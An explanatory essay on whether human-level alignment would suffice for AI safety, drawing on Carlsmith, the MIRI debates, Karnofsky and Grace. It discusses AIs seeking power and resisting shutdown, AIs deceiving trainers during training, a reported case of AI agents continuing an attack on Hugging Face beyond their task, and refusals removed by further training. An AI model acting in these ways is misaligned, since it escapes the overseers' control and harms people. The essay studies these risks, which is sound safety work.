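# Would an AI only as aligned as a typical human be safe enough? Human-level alignment, approximate alignment and existential risk

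## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Some people who study AI risk argue that a powerful AI could be safe without having perfect values. They say that if its intentions were no worse than an ordinary person's, most of the existential risk from AI would be gone.

The claim is that an AI with the conscience of an ordinary employee would be safe enough, though not morally perfect, even if it could do the work of a large research institute. Such an AI would read the literature, design experiments, write the software to analyse them and run hundreds of projects at once. It would do roughly what its managers asked, mostly tell the truth and sometimes cut a corner on a dull task, but it would refuse in horror if someone proposed killing the people in the next town.

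If the claim is true, AI developers would only have to reproduce a level of decency that billions of people already have. They would not have to settle what is ultimately good, or write it down without error. If the claim is false, a developer who stopped at that level would release a dangerous system while believing it was safe.

### Risk, capability and alignment

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) similarly describes an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Permanence is the important part. A pandemic that killed a tenth of all people would be terrible but not existential, because the survivors could rebuild. An AI that permanently took away people's say over the future could count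 as existential even if it killed no one.

The terms "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) and "superintelligence" describe only an AI's abilities. An AGI can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. A superintelligence is far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task.

Alignment concerns what a system is trying to do. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI whose designers want it to make money on the stock market. If it misjudges a share price and loses money, it is not misaligned, because it was still trying to do what they wanted. Misaligned behaviour comes from a problem with the system's objectives, and it can be highly competent. Carlsmith compares it to an employee stealing from the company rather than giving a bad presentation.

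The word "alignment" covers at least two properties. An AI has *intent alignment* if it is trying to do what its operators want it to do. It has *value alignment* if its own goals match what people value, whether or not anyone instructs it. If the operator wants as many apples as possible, a value-aligned AI might want apples too. An intent-aligned AI, in the sense that Carlsmith takes from the researcher Paul Christiano, forms a hypothesis about whether the operator wants apples or oranges and acts on it. Intent alignment therefore requires much less general agreement between an AI and its operator. Carlsmith notes, for example, that a house-cleaning robot need not share its owner's politics.

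An AI is *corrigible* if it accepts correction, retraining and shutdown by its operators. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced the concept. In a 2021 debate with the safety researcher Rohin Shah, *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, he said he meant the motivations that would keep an AI from wanting to kill its builders after they had failed to build it exactly right. His colleague Nate Soares added that obedience in a weak AI is poor evidence of corrigibility, because the AI might obey for other reasons. It might be pursuing good ends on its own judgement and see no reason to object yet, or it might be pursuing some other end and have calculated that resistance would get it shut down.

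Human-level alignment means being as well-intentioned and restrained as a typical human. It does not fit neatly under any of these headings. An ordinary employee follows instructions, which resembles intent alignment, but only as far as their own values allow. People are also not corrigible in any strong sense, since few would let an employer rewrite their personality. Yudkowsky said in his debate with Shah that if he woke up in an alien world, he would ask a lot of questions and act carefully, even though he is not corrigible.

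The phrase "human-level alignment" is easy to misread because "human-level" more often describes ability. Capability and alignment are separate scales. Stockfish, the leading chess program, plays far better than any person but has no concern for its opponents. A small child may be full of goodwill and able to do very little. Writers on AI risk use the term "orthogonality thesis" for the general principle that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal.

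A more capable AI will probably understand human wishes better, but it won't necessarily respect them more. Carlsmith expects advanced systems to learn what people want as they become capable, and he thinks the difficulty is getting them to pursue it for its own sake. *The Problem*, MIRI's 2025 introduction to the subject, gives the example of an AI that answers an ethics test just as its developers would like without holding the values its answers express.

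There is also little reason to expect AI capability to stop at the human level. MIRI points to AlphaGo Zero, a program that started with no knowledge of the board game Go and within three days played far better than any human, without studying human games. MIRI adds that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. The question is therefore whether an AI would be safe enough if it had an ordinary person's conscience and abilities that no ordinary person has ever had.

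### Why most goals favour power

An AI can be dangerous without hating anyone. The usual argument, called *instrumental convergence*, is that most goals give an agent a reason to gain power and avoid shutdown.

MIRI's example is an AI whose goal is to move a ball up a hill. A person in the way is an obstacle, like a wall. If someone switches the AI off, the ball stays at the bottom, so plans in which the AI keeps running score better than plans in which it stops. The ball probably also stays at the bottom if someone gives the AI a new goal. Money, computers and influence all make success more likely. The AI doesn't need a survival instinct or feelings about the ball to favor such plans, only skill at finding plans that work.

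Carlsmith treats instrumental convergence as an empirical hypothesis about systems that make plans and understand how power over people and their environment would affect those plans. He expects misaligned goals in such systems to produce power-seeking "in general and by default". He offers some evidence from a simple experiment, in which OpenAI trained two teams of AIs to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. OpenAI rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, but the hiders learned to seize the ramps and lock them away before the seekers could use them. The result shows the mechanism at work, but it does not tell us much about advanced AI, because the simulated world was tiny and nobody was training the AIs to leave the ramps alone.

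Not every misaligned goal leads an AI to seek power. Carlsmith imagines an AI running an electrical grid that, because of a flaw in its objectives, sends power to only one of two towns during certain storms. This could do serious harm, but it would threaten humanity's future only if the AI also began, say, to break into other computers or to resist the engineers who came to fix it.

People seem to be a counterexample, since they plan and understand their situation, yet most never try to rule anything. Carlsmith answers that gaining power usually requires large sacrifices from them. They have roughly the same abilities as their neighbours, the law constrains them, and many ways of gaining power would violate ethical limits they value intrinsically. He observes that few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar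 cheque.

Some of the restraint we see in people comes from conscience, and an AI with the same conscience would share it. The rest comes from people's own weakness and from others' vigilance, and an AI could be as aligned as a typical human without being constrained by either.

### How the question arose

Online debates that began in September 2021 did much to shape the present dispute. MIRI staff argued in chatrooms with researchers from other groups about how hard alignment would be and how fast AI would advance, and MIRI published the logs almost unedited. Yudkowsky was the main pessimist, and his opponents included Christiano, Shah and Richard Ngo, another safety researcher.

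Shah's disagreement came closest to the present question. He accepted that an AI able to change the world must be good at planning towards outcomes, and that such planning is frightening, but only if it serves a bad goal. He saw a real chance that an AI would end up with a goal good enough to avoid existential catastrophe even without much work on alignment. He and Yudkowsky then discussed an AI that learns from human judgements about everyday cases, such as how to reply to an email, and later has to act when the stakes are enormous. Shah thought the outcome was uncertain. Yudkowsky was confident of disaster because he expected the AI's skill at planning to carry over to the new situations and its willingness to accept correction to fail.

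In the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations AMA discussion*, which closed the series in March 2022, a reader asked Yudkowsky whether he would destroy the world if he were superintelligent. The reader reasoned that if he would not, something in human thinking must prevent it, and perhaps engineers could transfer it to an AGI. Yudkowsky answered that his fellow humans would do well if he were superintelligent, because he happens to want them to, but he called that wish a "weird unpredictable desire". He said that evolution had selected his ancestors purely for passing on their genes, yet he does not care about passing on his own at all, so from the point of view of natural selection he *would* destroy the world.

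This gives some support to both sides. The reader replied that at least one physical system with a tolerable goal evidently exists, even if nobody knows how to copy it. Yudkowsky argued that evolution, in making humans, did not produce what it was selecting for, and that the makers of an AI are in the same position as evolution was.

Later in 2022 Yudkowsky made it explicit that he wanted only a significant chance, with a modest numerical threshold, that a really powerful AI would leave any survivors at all. He thought existing methods were not on course to provide even that. He was not demanding proofs, an AI that matched human values exactly, or one that could resolve moral dilemmas on which sensible people differ. Saying that AI need not be perfect therefore does not answer him, because he already agrees and disputes only that a humbler aim is within reach.

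A lower standard of alignment might not be easier to meet. Another reader in the 2022 discussion asked whether developers could more easily build a "semi-aligned" AGI, one that would steer towards a flawed future but avoid the worst. The respondent said no, because this would be at least as hard as aligning an AI on a limited task that made the world safe, and accepting a worse future would bring no benefit. On this view, the hard part is reliably giving an AI any chosen goal, and it is just as hard when the goal is mediocre.

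Opinions still vary widely. In *The Problem*, MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction without an aggressive government response at upward of 90 per cent. Holden Karnofsky, in *Success without dignity*, sees a nontrivial chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field of AI safety hardly grows and makes no surprising discoveries. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes a hopeful route in which developers first build AIs that resemble digital copies of exceptionally reliable and able humans, then hand those AIs the remaining alignment problems. That standard is higher than the typical human but well short of perfection. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that parts of the problem have proved easier than researchers feared. One of those researchers, David Dalrymple, finds current models more aligned than he expected but still puts the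 bottom of his range for existential risk at 5 per cent.

### What would settle it

Four questions decide whether human-level alignment would be safe enough.

An AI could be as aligned as a typical human in one sense but not in another, because both "typical human" and "aligned" have several meanings. A typical human could be the average of all humanity, a conscientious professional, or someone whose behaviour we have seen only under the oversight of colleagues and courts. Being aligned could mean obeying an employer, caring about other people, or just not wanting to kill them.

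*Even if human and AI alignment are just as easy* points out that nobody has ever tested whether typical people stay trustworthy when every outside incentive for good behaviour is removed, and that it is hard to see how anyone could. Carlsmith distinguishes "full" from "practical" alignment. A fully aligned system would not misbehave on any physically possible input, whereas a practically aligned one behaves well on the inputs it will in fact receive. Most honest employees have only ever shown the practical kind, and superhuman ability would give an AI opportunities that no employee has had.

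According to the thesis of value fragility, if an agent with the power to reshape the whole world pursued even a slightly wrong ideal, the resulting future would be worth almost nothing. People with different values mostly live together without catastrophe, but none of them has ever had that much power. An ordinary person's values may be too inaccurate for a powerful AI if the thesis is right, but easily accurate enough if it is wrong.

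How well aligned an AI needs to be also depends on what people ask it to do and whether it accepts correction. A conscience good enough for running a laboratory may not be good enough for governing the world, and flaws that would be ruinous in a system that does not accept correction can be tolerable in one that does. Yudkowsky believes that the first powerful AI would have to carry out a "pivotal act", one that ends the danger of someone else building a world-destroying AI. If something less drastic would be enough, the AI might not need as good a character.

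## What "as aligned as a typical human" and "marginally better than humans" can mean

The phrase "as aligned as a typical human" can describe at least four standards. An AI could have a typical person's values. It could behave as a typical person does when law, reputation and limited power hold them back. It could be as trustworthy as a professional whom an employer has chosen carefully. Or it could be no more dangerous than a person drawn at random from the population, which includes a few very dangerous people as well as the harmless majority.

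Three imaginary people show how much these standards differ. An honest clerk in an insurance office pays valid claims, follows the rules and has never had much opportunity to do otherwise. A kind woman gives her time and money to strangers, but would fight anyone who tried to shut her down the way an engineer might shut down an AI. A very rare kind of man would kill millions of people if he could, but so far he has lacked the means.

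### Having a typical person's values

If "as aligned as a typical human" refers to values, the clerk meets the standard only if he is honest because he cares about honesty. The man who would kill millions doesn't meet it, and the kind woman easily does, because wanting to stay alive is one of the most typical human values.

A typical person's values are harder to identify than this suggests. In the MIRI discussion of March 2022, one participant imagined an AI whose every thought could be inspected, and still could not say whether it would be aligned with its owner. It might serve the owner as they are today or as they will be over a lifetime, and it might take either side in the owner's inner conflicts. Another comment described a person as a balance between parts that want different things, such as storing fat for the winter and attracting a mate. A powerful AI that tried to satisfy each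 part separately might put one in a vat of glucose and the other in the body of a beautiful statue. It would then not need to balance the parts, although balancing them is what the person does.

Some typical values are also harmful. A commentary titled *But how likely are we to create a dangerous paperclipper whilst aiming* points out that certain human values make people dangerous to one another, almost to an existential degree. It raises the possibility that developers could identify the morally relevant values more easily than they could reproduce all human values. An AI with only the morally relevant values would have better values than a typical person, and developers might have fewer values to reproduce.

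Human goodwill also depends on whom people regard as their own kind. The reader who asked Yudkowsky whether he would destroy the world suggested copying his goodwill into a machine so that it would see people as its "fellow humans". In the same exchange in the MIRI discussion, a commenter observed that people destroy much of the biosphere in pursuit of their own goals, although some care enough about animals and rainforests that they may prevent its total destruction. An AI with typical human values could still be dangerous if it saw other AIs as its own kind and cared about humans only as much as people care about wildlife.

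The kind woman is an awkward case because she has typical values but is not corrigible. Shah and Yudkowsky discussed a similar agent, an AI that learns its goal by observing people. Yudkowsky said that once this AI had found the right goal, it would not let anyone shut it down, and that this would be fine because the goal was right by assumption. We can't assume that an ordinary person's values are right.

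Shah later asked whether a person with enhanced intelligence could help an alien civilisation while accepting the aliens' corrections. Yudkowsky answered with the example of the Babyeaters, an invented species that eats its own babies. He said he could help them on those terms but would not want to without an enormous bribe, because he does not want what they want. He did not consider this a defect in himself. Decent people resist correction from anyone whose aims seem monstrous to them, and an AI with a decent person's values would presumably do the same if its operators' aims came to seem monstrous to it.

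### Behaving as people do under constraint

Most of what we know about typical people comes from watching them in ordinary circumstances, where police, employers and neighbours can punish them. An AI could behave the same way in similar circumstances without having the same motives. If behaving this way is enough to count as being "as aligned as a typical human", the clerk would qualify. So would the kind woman, at least until someone tried to shut her down, and the man who would kill millions, as long as he lacked the means.

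How far this standard differs from the standard of typical values depends on why people behave well. Shah and Yudkowsky debated why people who do science don't take over the world in order to do the best possible science. Shah suspected that most of them wouldn't want to even if they were cleverer. Yudkowsky gave several answers, all of which he called dumb. He said that even clever people are not much cleverer than other people, so they can't take over. He added that groups with better engineering did take over large parts of the world from groups with worse engineering. He also claimed that Francis Bacon, whom he credited with inventing the idea of science, did want to use it to take over the world.

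Both men offered only examples. If Shah is right, people mostly behave well for reasons that would still hold if they were much more capable, and an AI with the same reasons would behave well too. If Yudkowsky is right, good behaviour among people of similar strength is poor evidence about an AI with options that ordinary people have never had, even setting aside how power affects a person's character.

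Yudkowsky gave two examples of how the same motives can produce different behaviour when the options change. Early humans ate healthily because ice cream did not exist. A weak AI might grab the hand of someone about to fall off a cliff because a rescued human satisfies its goal better than a fallen one, and those are the only outcomes it can bring about. Once it can reshape the world, keeping people alive may contribute almost nothing to its goal.

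Christiano said in the MIRI discussion that when alignment methods fail to carry over to more capable systems, they typically work until the AI can overpower or outsmart its overseers, and then break down. Training constrains most of the AI's behaviour before that point and little of it afterwards. Developers can easily test whether an AI behaves like a typical person under supervision, but on Christiano's account they learn little from the test about the later stage, which matters most.

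### The chosen professional and the person drawn at random

Employers try to fill positions of great trust with people who are more trustworthy than the typical person. A bank looks for a record of honest work, checks references, gives new staff limited authority and dismisses those who abuse it. An AI as trustworthy as the staff who remain would be well above the human average.

The bank would probably hire the clerk, and it would reject the man who would kill millions if it found him out. The kind woman's case depends on whether shutdown is more like dismissal or death. A good professional hands over the keys when she loses her job, but no employer expects her to accept death. So a developer who wants an AI to be as reliable as a good professional also needs it to treat shutdown as a dismissal.

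Vetting an AI may also be harder than vetting a person. A participant in the MIRI discussion worried that operators would check too few things. They might ask whether the AI will cure cancer, be told yes, and switch it on without asking whether its plan would leave people able to build more AIs for other problems. The participant compared this with ordinary software, where programmers soon notice a bug that stops a program from working but may miss one that makes it do something unintended, unless somebody thought to test for it. Employers can miss things too, but they have long experience of what can be wrong with a person.

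A person drawn at random from the population would usually be like the clerk or the kind woman, but could be like the man who would kill millions. An AI can therefore meet this standard and still have a small chance of being like him. How much that matters depends on the number of draws.

Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million would kill millions if given the means. Picking one person at random would then be very safe. If *p* is the chance that one draw produces such a person, the chance of getting at least one in *n* independent draws is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a million draws the chance is about 63 per cent, and among eight billion people there would be about 8,000 such people. One respondent in the MIRI discussion made a similar point about whether everyone who had an AGI would keep it off the internet, saying that you could not give every human a nuclear weapon and expect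 nobody to use theirs. Copies of a single AI are not independent draws, because they share the original's character.

Nobody knows the true proportion, and it depends on what counts as dangerous. In the debate between Shah and Yudkowsky, Ngo remarked that plenty of people would be willing to use even a narrow AI, one with limited abilities, to do things that could destroy the world. A respondent in the MIRI discussion was much less worried about people who set out to kill everyone. The respondent argued that wiping out humanity is hard for anyone not aiming at exactly that, and that nobody is putting vast resources into viruses designed for it. These remarks are compatible, because far more people might risk a catastrophe to get something else they wanted than would seek one for its own sake. To be no more dangerous than a random person, an AI would have to be no more likely than people are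 to risk a catastrophe or to seek one.

### What "marginally better" compares

"Marginally better than humans" is just as ambiguous. It could mean that an AI is slightly more capable than people, has slightly better intentions, or is slightly better at one decisive task. It could also mean that a world with the AI is slightly safer than a world that people run alone.

If the AI is only slightly more capable, people might be able to stop it even if its intentions were bad. A participant in the MIRI discussion cited an experiment in which AIs of different sizes played the board game Hex. Over much of the range, an AI needed about twice as much computing power as its opponent to win two-thirds of the games. A simple model, in which each player draws one random number per unit of computing power and the highest number wins, gives the same result. A player with *k* times its opponent's computing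 power draws *k* of every *k* + 1 numbers, so it wins with probability *k*/(*k* + 1). A player with twice the computing power therefore wins two-thirds of the games, but one with 10 per cent more wins only about 52 per cent, and a player would need 99 times as much to win 99 per cent.

The participant found this encouraging, because governments that controlled most of the world's data centres might then outmatch a rogue AI. Another respondent thought that a real conflict between AIs would favour the attacker, because no one can build a defence that withstands the best weapon against it, and extra intelligence mostly gives an AI time to strike first. If so, a small lead could decide the outcome. Hex is weak evidence about such a conflict, since the players take turns and neither can destroy the other before the game begins.

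An AI with slightly better intentions than people on average could still be more likely to cause a catastrophe. Suppose one person in a million does a million units of harm over their life and everyone else does one unit, so the average is about two. Suppose also that an AI does no everyday harm but has a 1.5 in a million chance of doing a million units. Its expected harm is 1.5 units, which is less than the average person's, but it is 50% more likely than a randomly chosen person to do enormous harm. A developer who measured only everyday honesty and helpfulness would notice the improvement but not the higher risk of catastrophe.

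An AI might also be only slightly better than people at one important task. Shah and Yudkowsky discussed an assistant that would examine the inside of another AI and label its parts in terms people could understand. Shah thought it plausible that a system could do this without being very general or good at pursuing goals in the world. Such an AI might have no intentions worth comparing with a person's, so the idea of human-level alignment would hardly apply to it.

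Success at such a task would not necessarily make the world safer. In the MIRI discussion, one participant proposed a narrow AI that would predict how atoms behave, so that engineers could design tiny machines by dragging atoms around on a screen. Another replied that the bigger obstacle was assembling the machines, which nobody knew how to do. Someone then asked how the technology would save anyone, given how much it would advance computer hardware. Better hardware would make it easier for other people to build dangerous AIs.

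Whether an AI makes the world slightly safer depends heavily on how dangerous the world would be without it. If *a* is the chance that the AI itself causes an existential catastrophe and *r* is the risk that remains if it does not, the total risk is *a* + (1 − *a*)*r*. An AI with a 5 per cent chance of causing catastrophe that reduced the combined risk from everything else to 1 per cent would leave a total risk of about 6 per cent. That is much better than a 20 per cent risk without the AI, but far worse than a 0.1 per cent risk. People who expect someone else to build a lethal AI soon may therefore accept a system that others would consider reckless.

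Halving the harm from misaligned AI can mean several things. In the MIRI discussion, a questioner asked how researchers would change their plans if they learned that misalignment would do half as much harm as they had thought. Shah gave the example of a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of moderate harm. The chance of extinction might fall to 5 per cent. It might stay at 10 per cent while the other outcomes became milder, or the worst outcome might become half as bad as extinction. He said that none of these changes would affect what he did, and that he would leave the field only if extinction were ruled out altogether. The claim that human-level alignment would remove most existential risk depends on how far the chance of catastrophe falls, and milder everyday harm does not support it.

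### Capability and alignment together

Capability and alignment are separate scales, so any claim about a "human-level" AI has to specify where the AI falls on each. The grid below shows what a system would be like at each combination of levels.

| Ability | Indifferent to people | As aligned as a typical human | Far better-intentioned than a typical human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below human level | Causes accidents, but people can stop it | A useful assistant with ordinary failings | A useful assistant with few failings |
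| At or slightly above human level | Dangerous, but may lack the means to take over | Resembles an ordinary colleague | Resembles an exceptionally good colleague |
| Far above human level | The usual picture of an AI catastrophe | Has an ordinary person's intentions and immense power | Safe if its values are close enough to right |

The claim that human-level alignment is enough concerns the middle column, and it has a cautious and a bold version. In the cautious version, a system with roughly human abilities and a typical person's intentions would be safe to use, and people could use it to make the next steps safe. In the bold version, a superintelligence with a typical person's intentions would itself be safe. People are general intelligences and have not destroyed the world, a point Ngo made when he said that not every AGI would be able to do so. This gives the cautious version some support,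 but there is no such precedent for the bold version.

It is easy to switch from one version to the other without noticing. In his debate with Shah, Yudkowsky accused optimists of doing this when they talk about an AI that "just helps humans". He said they picture it handing over complete instructions for building microscopic machines when someone asks how powerful it is, but giving a mathematician a hint about a theorem when someone asks how safe it is. He compared them to alchemists who hope that one metal can shine like gold, be as hard as steel and heal itself like flesh. Anyone who defends human-level alignment should therefore have the same system in mind when describing its usefulness and its safety.

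Shah accepted that this mistake is possible but denied that it always leads to optimism. In the MIRI discussion, he used arithmetic to show that treating properties as independent can make a combination seem either too likely or too unlikely. Half of all whole numbers are even and half are odd, so treating the two properties as independent implies that a quarter of numbers are both, when none are. Half are even and a quarter are divisible by four, so the same method implies that an eighth are both, when the true share is a quarter. Strong ability and good intentions might likewise exclude each other, as Yudkowsky tends to think, or they might go together more often than chance would suggest, and we can't tell which from the arithmetic.

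Developers may also find it hard to build an AI that fits the middle column. A questioner in the MIRI discussion asked what happens when alignment methods that worked on weaker systems fail on stronger ones. Christiano doubted that the result would be a recognisable near miss, in which the AI has absorbed some human values but not all of them. He expected its aims to drift in directions with little visible connection to its training. Another respondent broadly agreed, but still gave a 30 per cent chance to futures in which much of the intended behaviour carries over and something still goes wrong, such as one where people flourish on Earth while an AI keeps the rest of the universe. These were quick guesses, which the respondent said would probably change a great deal with more thought. If Christiano is right, though, "as aligned as a typical human" describes a narrow range between much better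 and much worse outcomes, and developers could not expect to land in it just by settling for less than full alignment.

### How long ability would stay near the human level

The cautious version of the claim depends on AIs staying near human ability long enough to be useful. MIRI argues that nothing would make progress stop at that level, and gives AlphaGo Zero as an example. The brain's abilities reflect what evolution could build with neurons and a limited energy supply, and computers do not share those limits.

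A laboratory might find it hard to keep its own system at human-level ability. In his debate with Shah, Yudkowsky described a company whose researchers keep finding ways to make a new AI do more with less computing power while the company argues about whether to let it trade shares. In his scenario, the company sees and understands the warning signs but has no real remedy, and meanwhile AGI becomes easier for everyone else to build. A company that stopped at human ability would therefore gain time only until a competitor went further.

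Good intentions would not keep an AI at a human level of intelligence either. When Shah and Yudkowsky discussed an AI that learns its goal from people, Shah said it would ask questions and take great care over irreversible actions. Yudkowsky added that it would make itself smarter as fast as possible, and Shah agreed. Many kind people would do the same if they could, since greater intelligence would help them do more good. An AI would stay at the human level only if it accepted limits on its own improvement, and a typical person's values don't guarantee that it would.

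Some people expected AI to spend hardly any time at human-level ability. One respondent in the MIRI discussion predicted that AGI would vastly exceed human intelligence, and destroy the world, long before anyone used it commercially. Companies have since sold increasingly capable general-purpose AIs to the public for several years. This is some evidence against the idea that dangerous ability will appear suddenly in a research laboratory, but it doesn't show how long systems will stay near the human level once they reach it in every kind of work.

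Even a short stage might be enough, because AIs can work in large numbers. Another respondent in the same discussion estimated that the equivalent of about 300 full-time people worked in or near AI safety in 2022. If a developer could run 100,000 AIs with the abilities of good researchers for six months, they would do 50,000 researcher-years of work, which would take a field of that size more than 160 years. The figure of 100,000 is only an illustration, and the real gain would be smaller because some thinking has to happen in sequence and some experiments take time.

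When someone proposes using an AGI for something weak, Yudkowsky often responds by suggesting that they start at once with humans instead. If help with reading the scientific literature could save the world, he told Shah, people should already be trying to spend at least $50 million on it. Shah replied that spending the money on good assistants did not seem crazy, though he agreed that it was not the main thing to think about. Yudkowsky's objection works well against plans for tasks that a few more people could do, but it is weaker when the work would need a hundred thousand good researchers, because no one can hire that many.

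Shah also thought that developers could lengthen the useful period. Some safety measures would fail against a superintelligence but would still raise the level of ability at which failure becomes fatal. One example is an AI that proposes plans without carrying them out. To cause extinction, its plans would have to be too complicated for the people following them to foresee the result. Shah thought it "non-trivially probable" that such measures would hold until an AI was able to end the danger from other AIs. Yudkowsky considered it a contradiction, like water that isn't wet, for a system to be both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to save the world.

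They also disagreed about what developers could learn in the meantime. Shah did not accept that experience with controllable systems would reveal almost nothing about a superintelligence. Yudkowsky said early failures teach something, but perhaps not enough. For example, the researchers who hoped to make great progress on AI in a single summer in the 1950s learned that the problem was harder than they thought, but they still did not know how to solve it the following year.

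This disagreement stems partly from different views of how ability grows. Shah expected AIs to improve gradually, as deeper rules of thumb replaced simple ones, whereas he took Yudkowsky to expect a sharper change when a system begins to plan in earnest. Gradual improvement would give developers a series of AIs, each slightly more capable than the last, and a fault in one would be a warning about the next. After a sharp change, the first AI able to overpower them could behave very differently from the last one they had tested.

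## The argument that human-level alignment would remove most of the risk

Human-level alignment would be safe enough only if several separate things are true of AIs, of people and of the world they share. The full argument has six premises:

1. Most of the existential risk from AI comes from AIs that would be willing to kill or disempower everyone.
2. Typical people are not willing to do that.
3. A typical person's unwillingness would survive a large increase in power.
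4. Modest differences between an AI's values and people's values do not ruin the future.
5. Well-behaved AIs can contain badly behaved ones.
6. The risks that remain are small.

If all six hold, making AIs as aligned as typical humans would remove most of the existential risk from AI. The argument does not show that developers can build such AIs.

Few people dispute premise 2, although the population includes rare exceptions. The bold version of the claim depends most on premises 3 and 4, because a superintelligence could impose its values on everyone and nobody could correct it. It could also easily contain weaker rogue AIs. In the cautious version, no single AI could impose its values, so premises 3 and 4 matter less, but premise 5 matters a great deal because somebody else may build a more capable AI. Both versions need premises 1 and 6 to justify the word "most".

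### A majority of well-behaved AIs

In 2023, Holden Karnofsky gave one of the best statements of the cautious version. In his scenario, developers train a model on a huge body of human writing and then reward it for work that human judges approve of. The model might learn from the writing what it ordinarily means to do what a supervisor hopes for, and a little reward training might then be enough to make it act that way. Or it might learn to do whatever earns the reward, including fooling the supervisor. Karnofsky thinks danger is likely by default but not certain. He finds it plausible that aligning AIs of about human ability is easy, and also plausible that it is "fiendishly hard".

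Karnofsky lists some measures that might improve the odds without any new breakthrough, though he does not claim that any of them is reliable. Developers could train "watchdog" AIs to argue that other AIs are dangerous, and human auditors could check a random sample of the arguments in depth. Developers could also search hard for situations in which an AI misbehaves and train it to behave better in them. They might also find a way to train an AI on its own internal states, so that dishonesty counts against it even when its answers look good.

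If alignment at this level turns out to be easy, companies could produce aligned AIs cheaply, and these would eventually greatly outnumber misaligned ones. The aligned AIs could then do an enormous amount of safety research. They might find a cheap method of alignment that also works on more capable systems, or demonstrate the danger so clearly that governments agree to monitor AI development and enforce standards. They might also become so good at repairing security holes that people could contain even extremely capable AIs. One strong result could be enough, so safety research would not have to keep up with progress in AI forever. The aligned AIs could then use their greater numbers to keep misaligned ones rare.

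Karnofsky considers three objections. AIs might pass through the human level too quickly to be useful, they might not reach it without acquiring ambitious aims of their own, or attack might be so much easier than defence that a few rogue AIs could defeat a large majority. He thinks each of these is less than 50 per cent likely, but together they could still make failure more likely than success. If each had a 40 per cent chance of being right and they were independent, the chance that all three were wrong would be 0.6³, or about 22 per cent. Karnofsky claims only that success is a real possibility, and his scenario supports that.

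The AIs in this scenario have intent alignment rather than an ordinary person's conscience. Karnofsky also limits the scenario to AI takeover and notes other risks. A large workforce of obedient AIs would help prevent a takeover by rogue AIs, but would also serve whoever gave the orders.

### Variation among people

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, offers the best defence of premise 4. People value different things, and probably still would after thinking about it for as long as they liked, so "human values" covers a range of possible values. If an AI's values fell within that range, a future shaped by the AI would be no worse for you, on average, than one shaped by other people's values. You might also reach different conclusions depending on how your thinking happened to go, so a slightly misaligned AI might have values you could have reached yourself.

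Grace adds that the range of tolerable values is wider than the range of human values. Even very bad people usually do nothing terrible, because it would not benefit them. An AI with somewhat worse values than any person's could be safe for the same reason. She expects incentives to restrain fewer kinds of AI as AIs become more capable, but not to stop working entirely.

She then asks how far an AI's values would be from the ones its developers intended, and calls this distance *d*. People also learn many of their values from examples, so the differences between people may come from much the same process as the errors in an AI's training. Developers could reduce *d* by using more examples, whereas parents have only a limited number to offer. To conclude that AI will be disastrous, someone would have to show that *d* is too large, not just above zero, and nobody knows what distance would be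 too large.

Grace makes one exception, for an AI that only pretends to have the intended values during training. Its real values could be almost anything, so *d* would probably be far too large. Her argument therefore depends less on how precisely developers can align an AI than on whether they can avoid creating one that deceives them.

Comparing AIs with other people is also less reassuring if one AI holds all the power. Some murderous dictators had values well within the human range. Grace partly acknowledges this problem when she says you might lose a great deal if someone else's values decided the whole future and you would otherwise have had a small share in shaping it. Her argument is therefore more convincing for an AI that is one of many than for an AI that rules alone, and it fails if value fragility is true.

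### Containing the badly behaved AIs

Grace also argues that human power comes mostly from society and only slightly from individual intelligence, which gives Premise 5 some support. A genius in the Stone Age might have struggled all day to get a pot of water, while a person of average intelligence today can order drinks from across the ocean. Even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann, the Manhattan Project needed about a hundred thousand people and several years to build the first atomic bombs. On this argument, an AI somewhat cleverer than any person would be no match for a whole society, especially one with many good AIs of its own. Grace accepts that AIs would probably be better than people at absorbing society's knowledge and working together. Her argument is about moderately superhuman AIs, and it is much weaker for a system far beyond them.

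*Is AI Alignment Enough?* raises the different difficulty that building an aligned AI does not stop a careless laboratory from building a misaligned one. Either the aligned AI must carry out a pivotal act, such as destroying the specialised chips that AI development requires, or people must agree not to build dangerous systems. In both cases, safety ultimately depends on restraining the builders. Karnofsky's scenario partly answers this, because careless companies might adopt a safe method if it were cheap and worked well. But if attack is much easier than defence, a single company that refused could cause a disaster.

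Karnofsky doubts that attackers have such a large advantage over defenders. Capable people who want to cause mass destruction, even if they would suffer greatly for it, occasionally appear, and none has brought down civilisation. This record is encouraging but limited, since none of them had help from an AI more capable than the experts trying to stop them. Karnofsky also thinks that if a large majority of AIs were good, their side might win even if fairly few humans survived.

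The well-behaved AIs would also have to resist bad examples. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems, into an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their intended task but continued anyway. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". People also follow their colleagues into wrongdoing, so an AI could do this and still be as aligned as a typical human. AIs assigned to watch others might behave better, but a majority of ordinary AIs would not necessarily restrain the rest.

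### Misuse

Even if people contained rogue AIs, they could still do great harm with obedient ones. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) describes this as a dilemma, because a misaligned AGI might take over the world and an aligned one might help its user do so. A would-be dictator could not carry out a long and complicated plan with an AI that kept pursuing its own aims, but alignment makes the AI reliable enough for the plan to work.

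The dilemma depends partly on whom the AI is aligned with. If it is aligned with one group, it may give no weight to the interests of anyone else. If it is aligned with every being whose interests matter morally, alignment need not make misuse more likely. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that reducing the risk of misalignment does not have to increase the risk of misuse, but they think that in practice it often will. Training that makes a model more helpful and honest also makes it a better source of dangerous information. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but a small amount of further training can remove the refusals.

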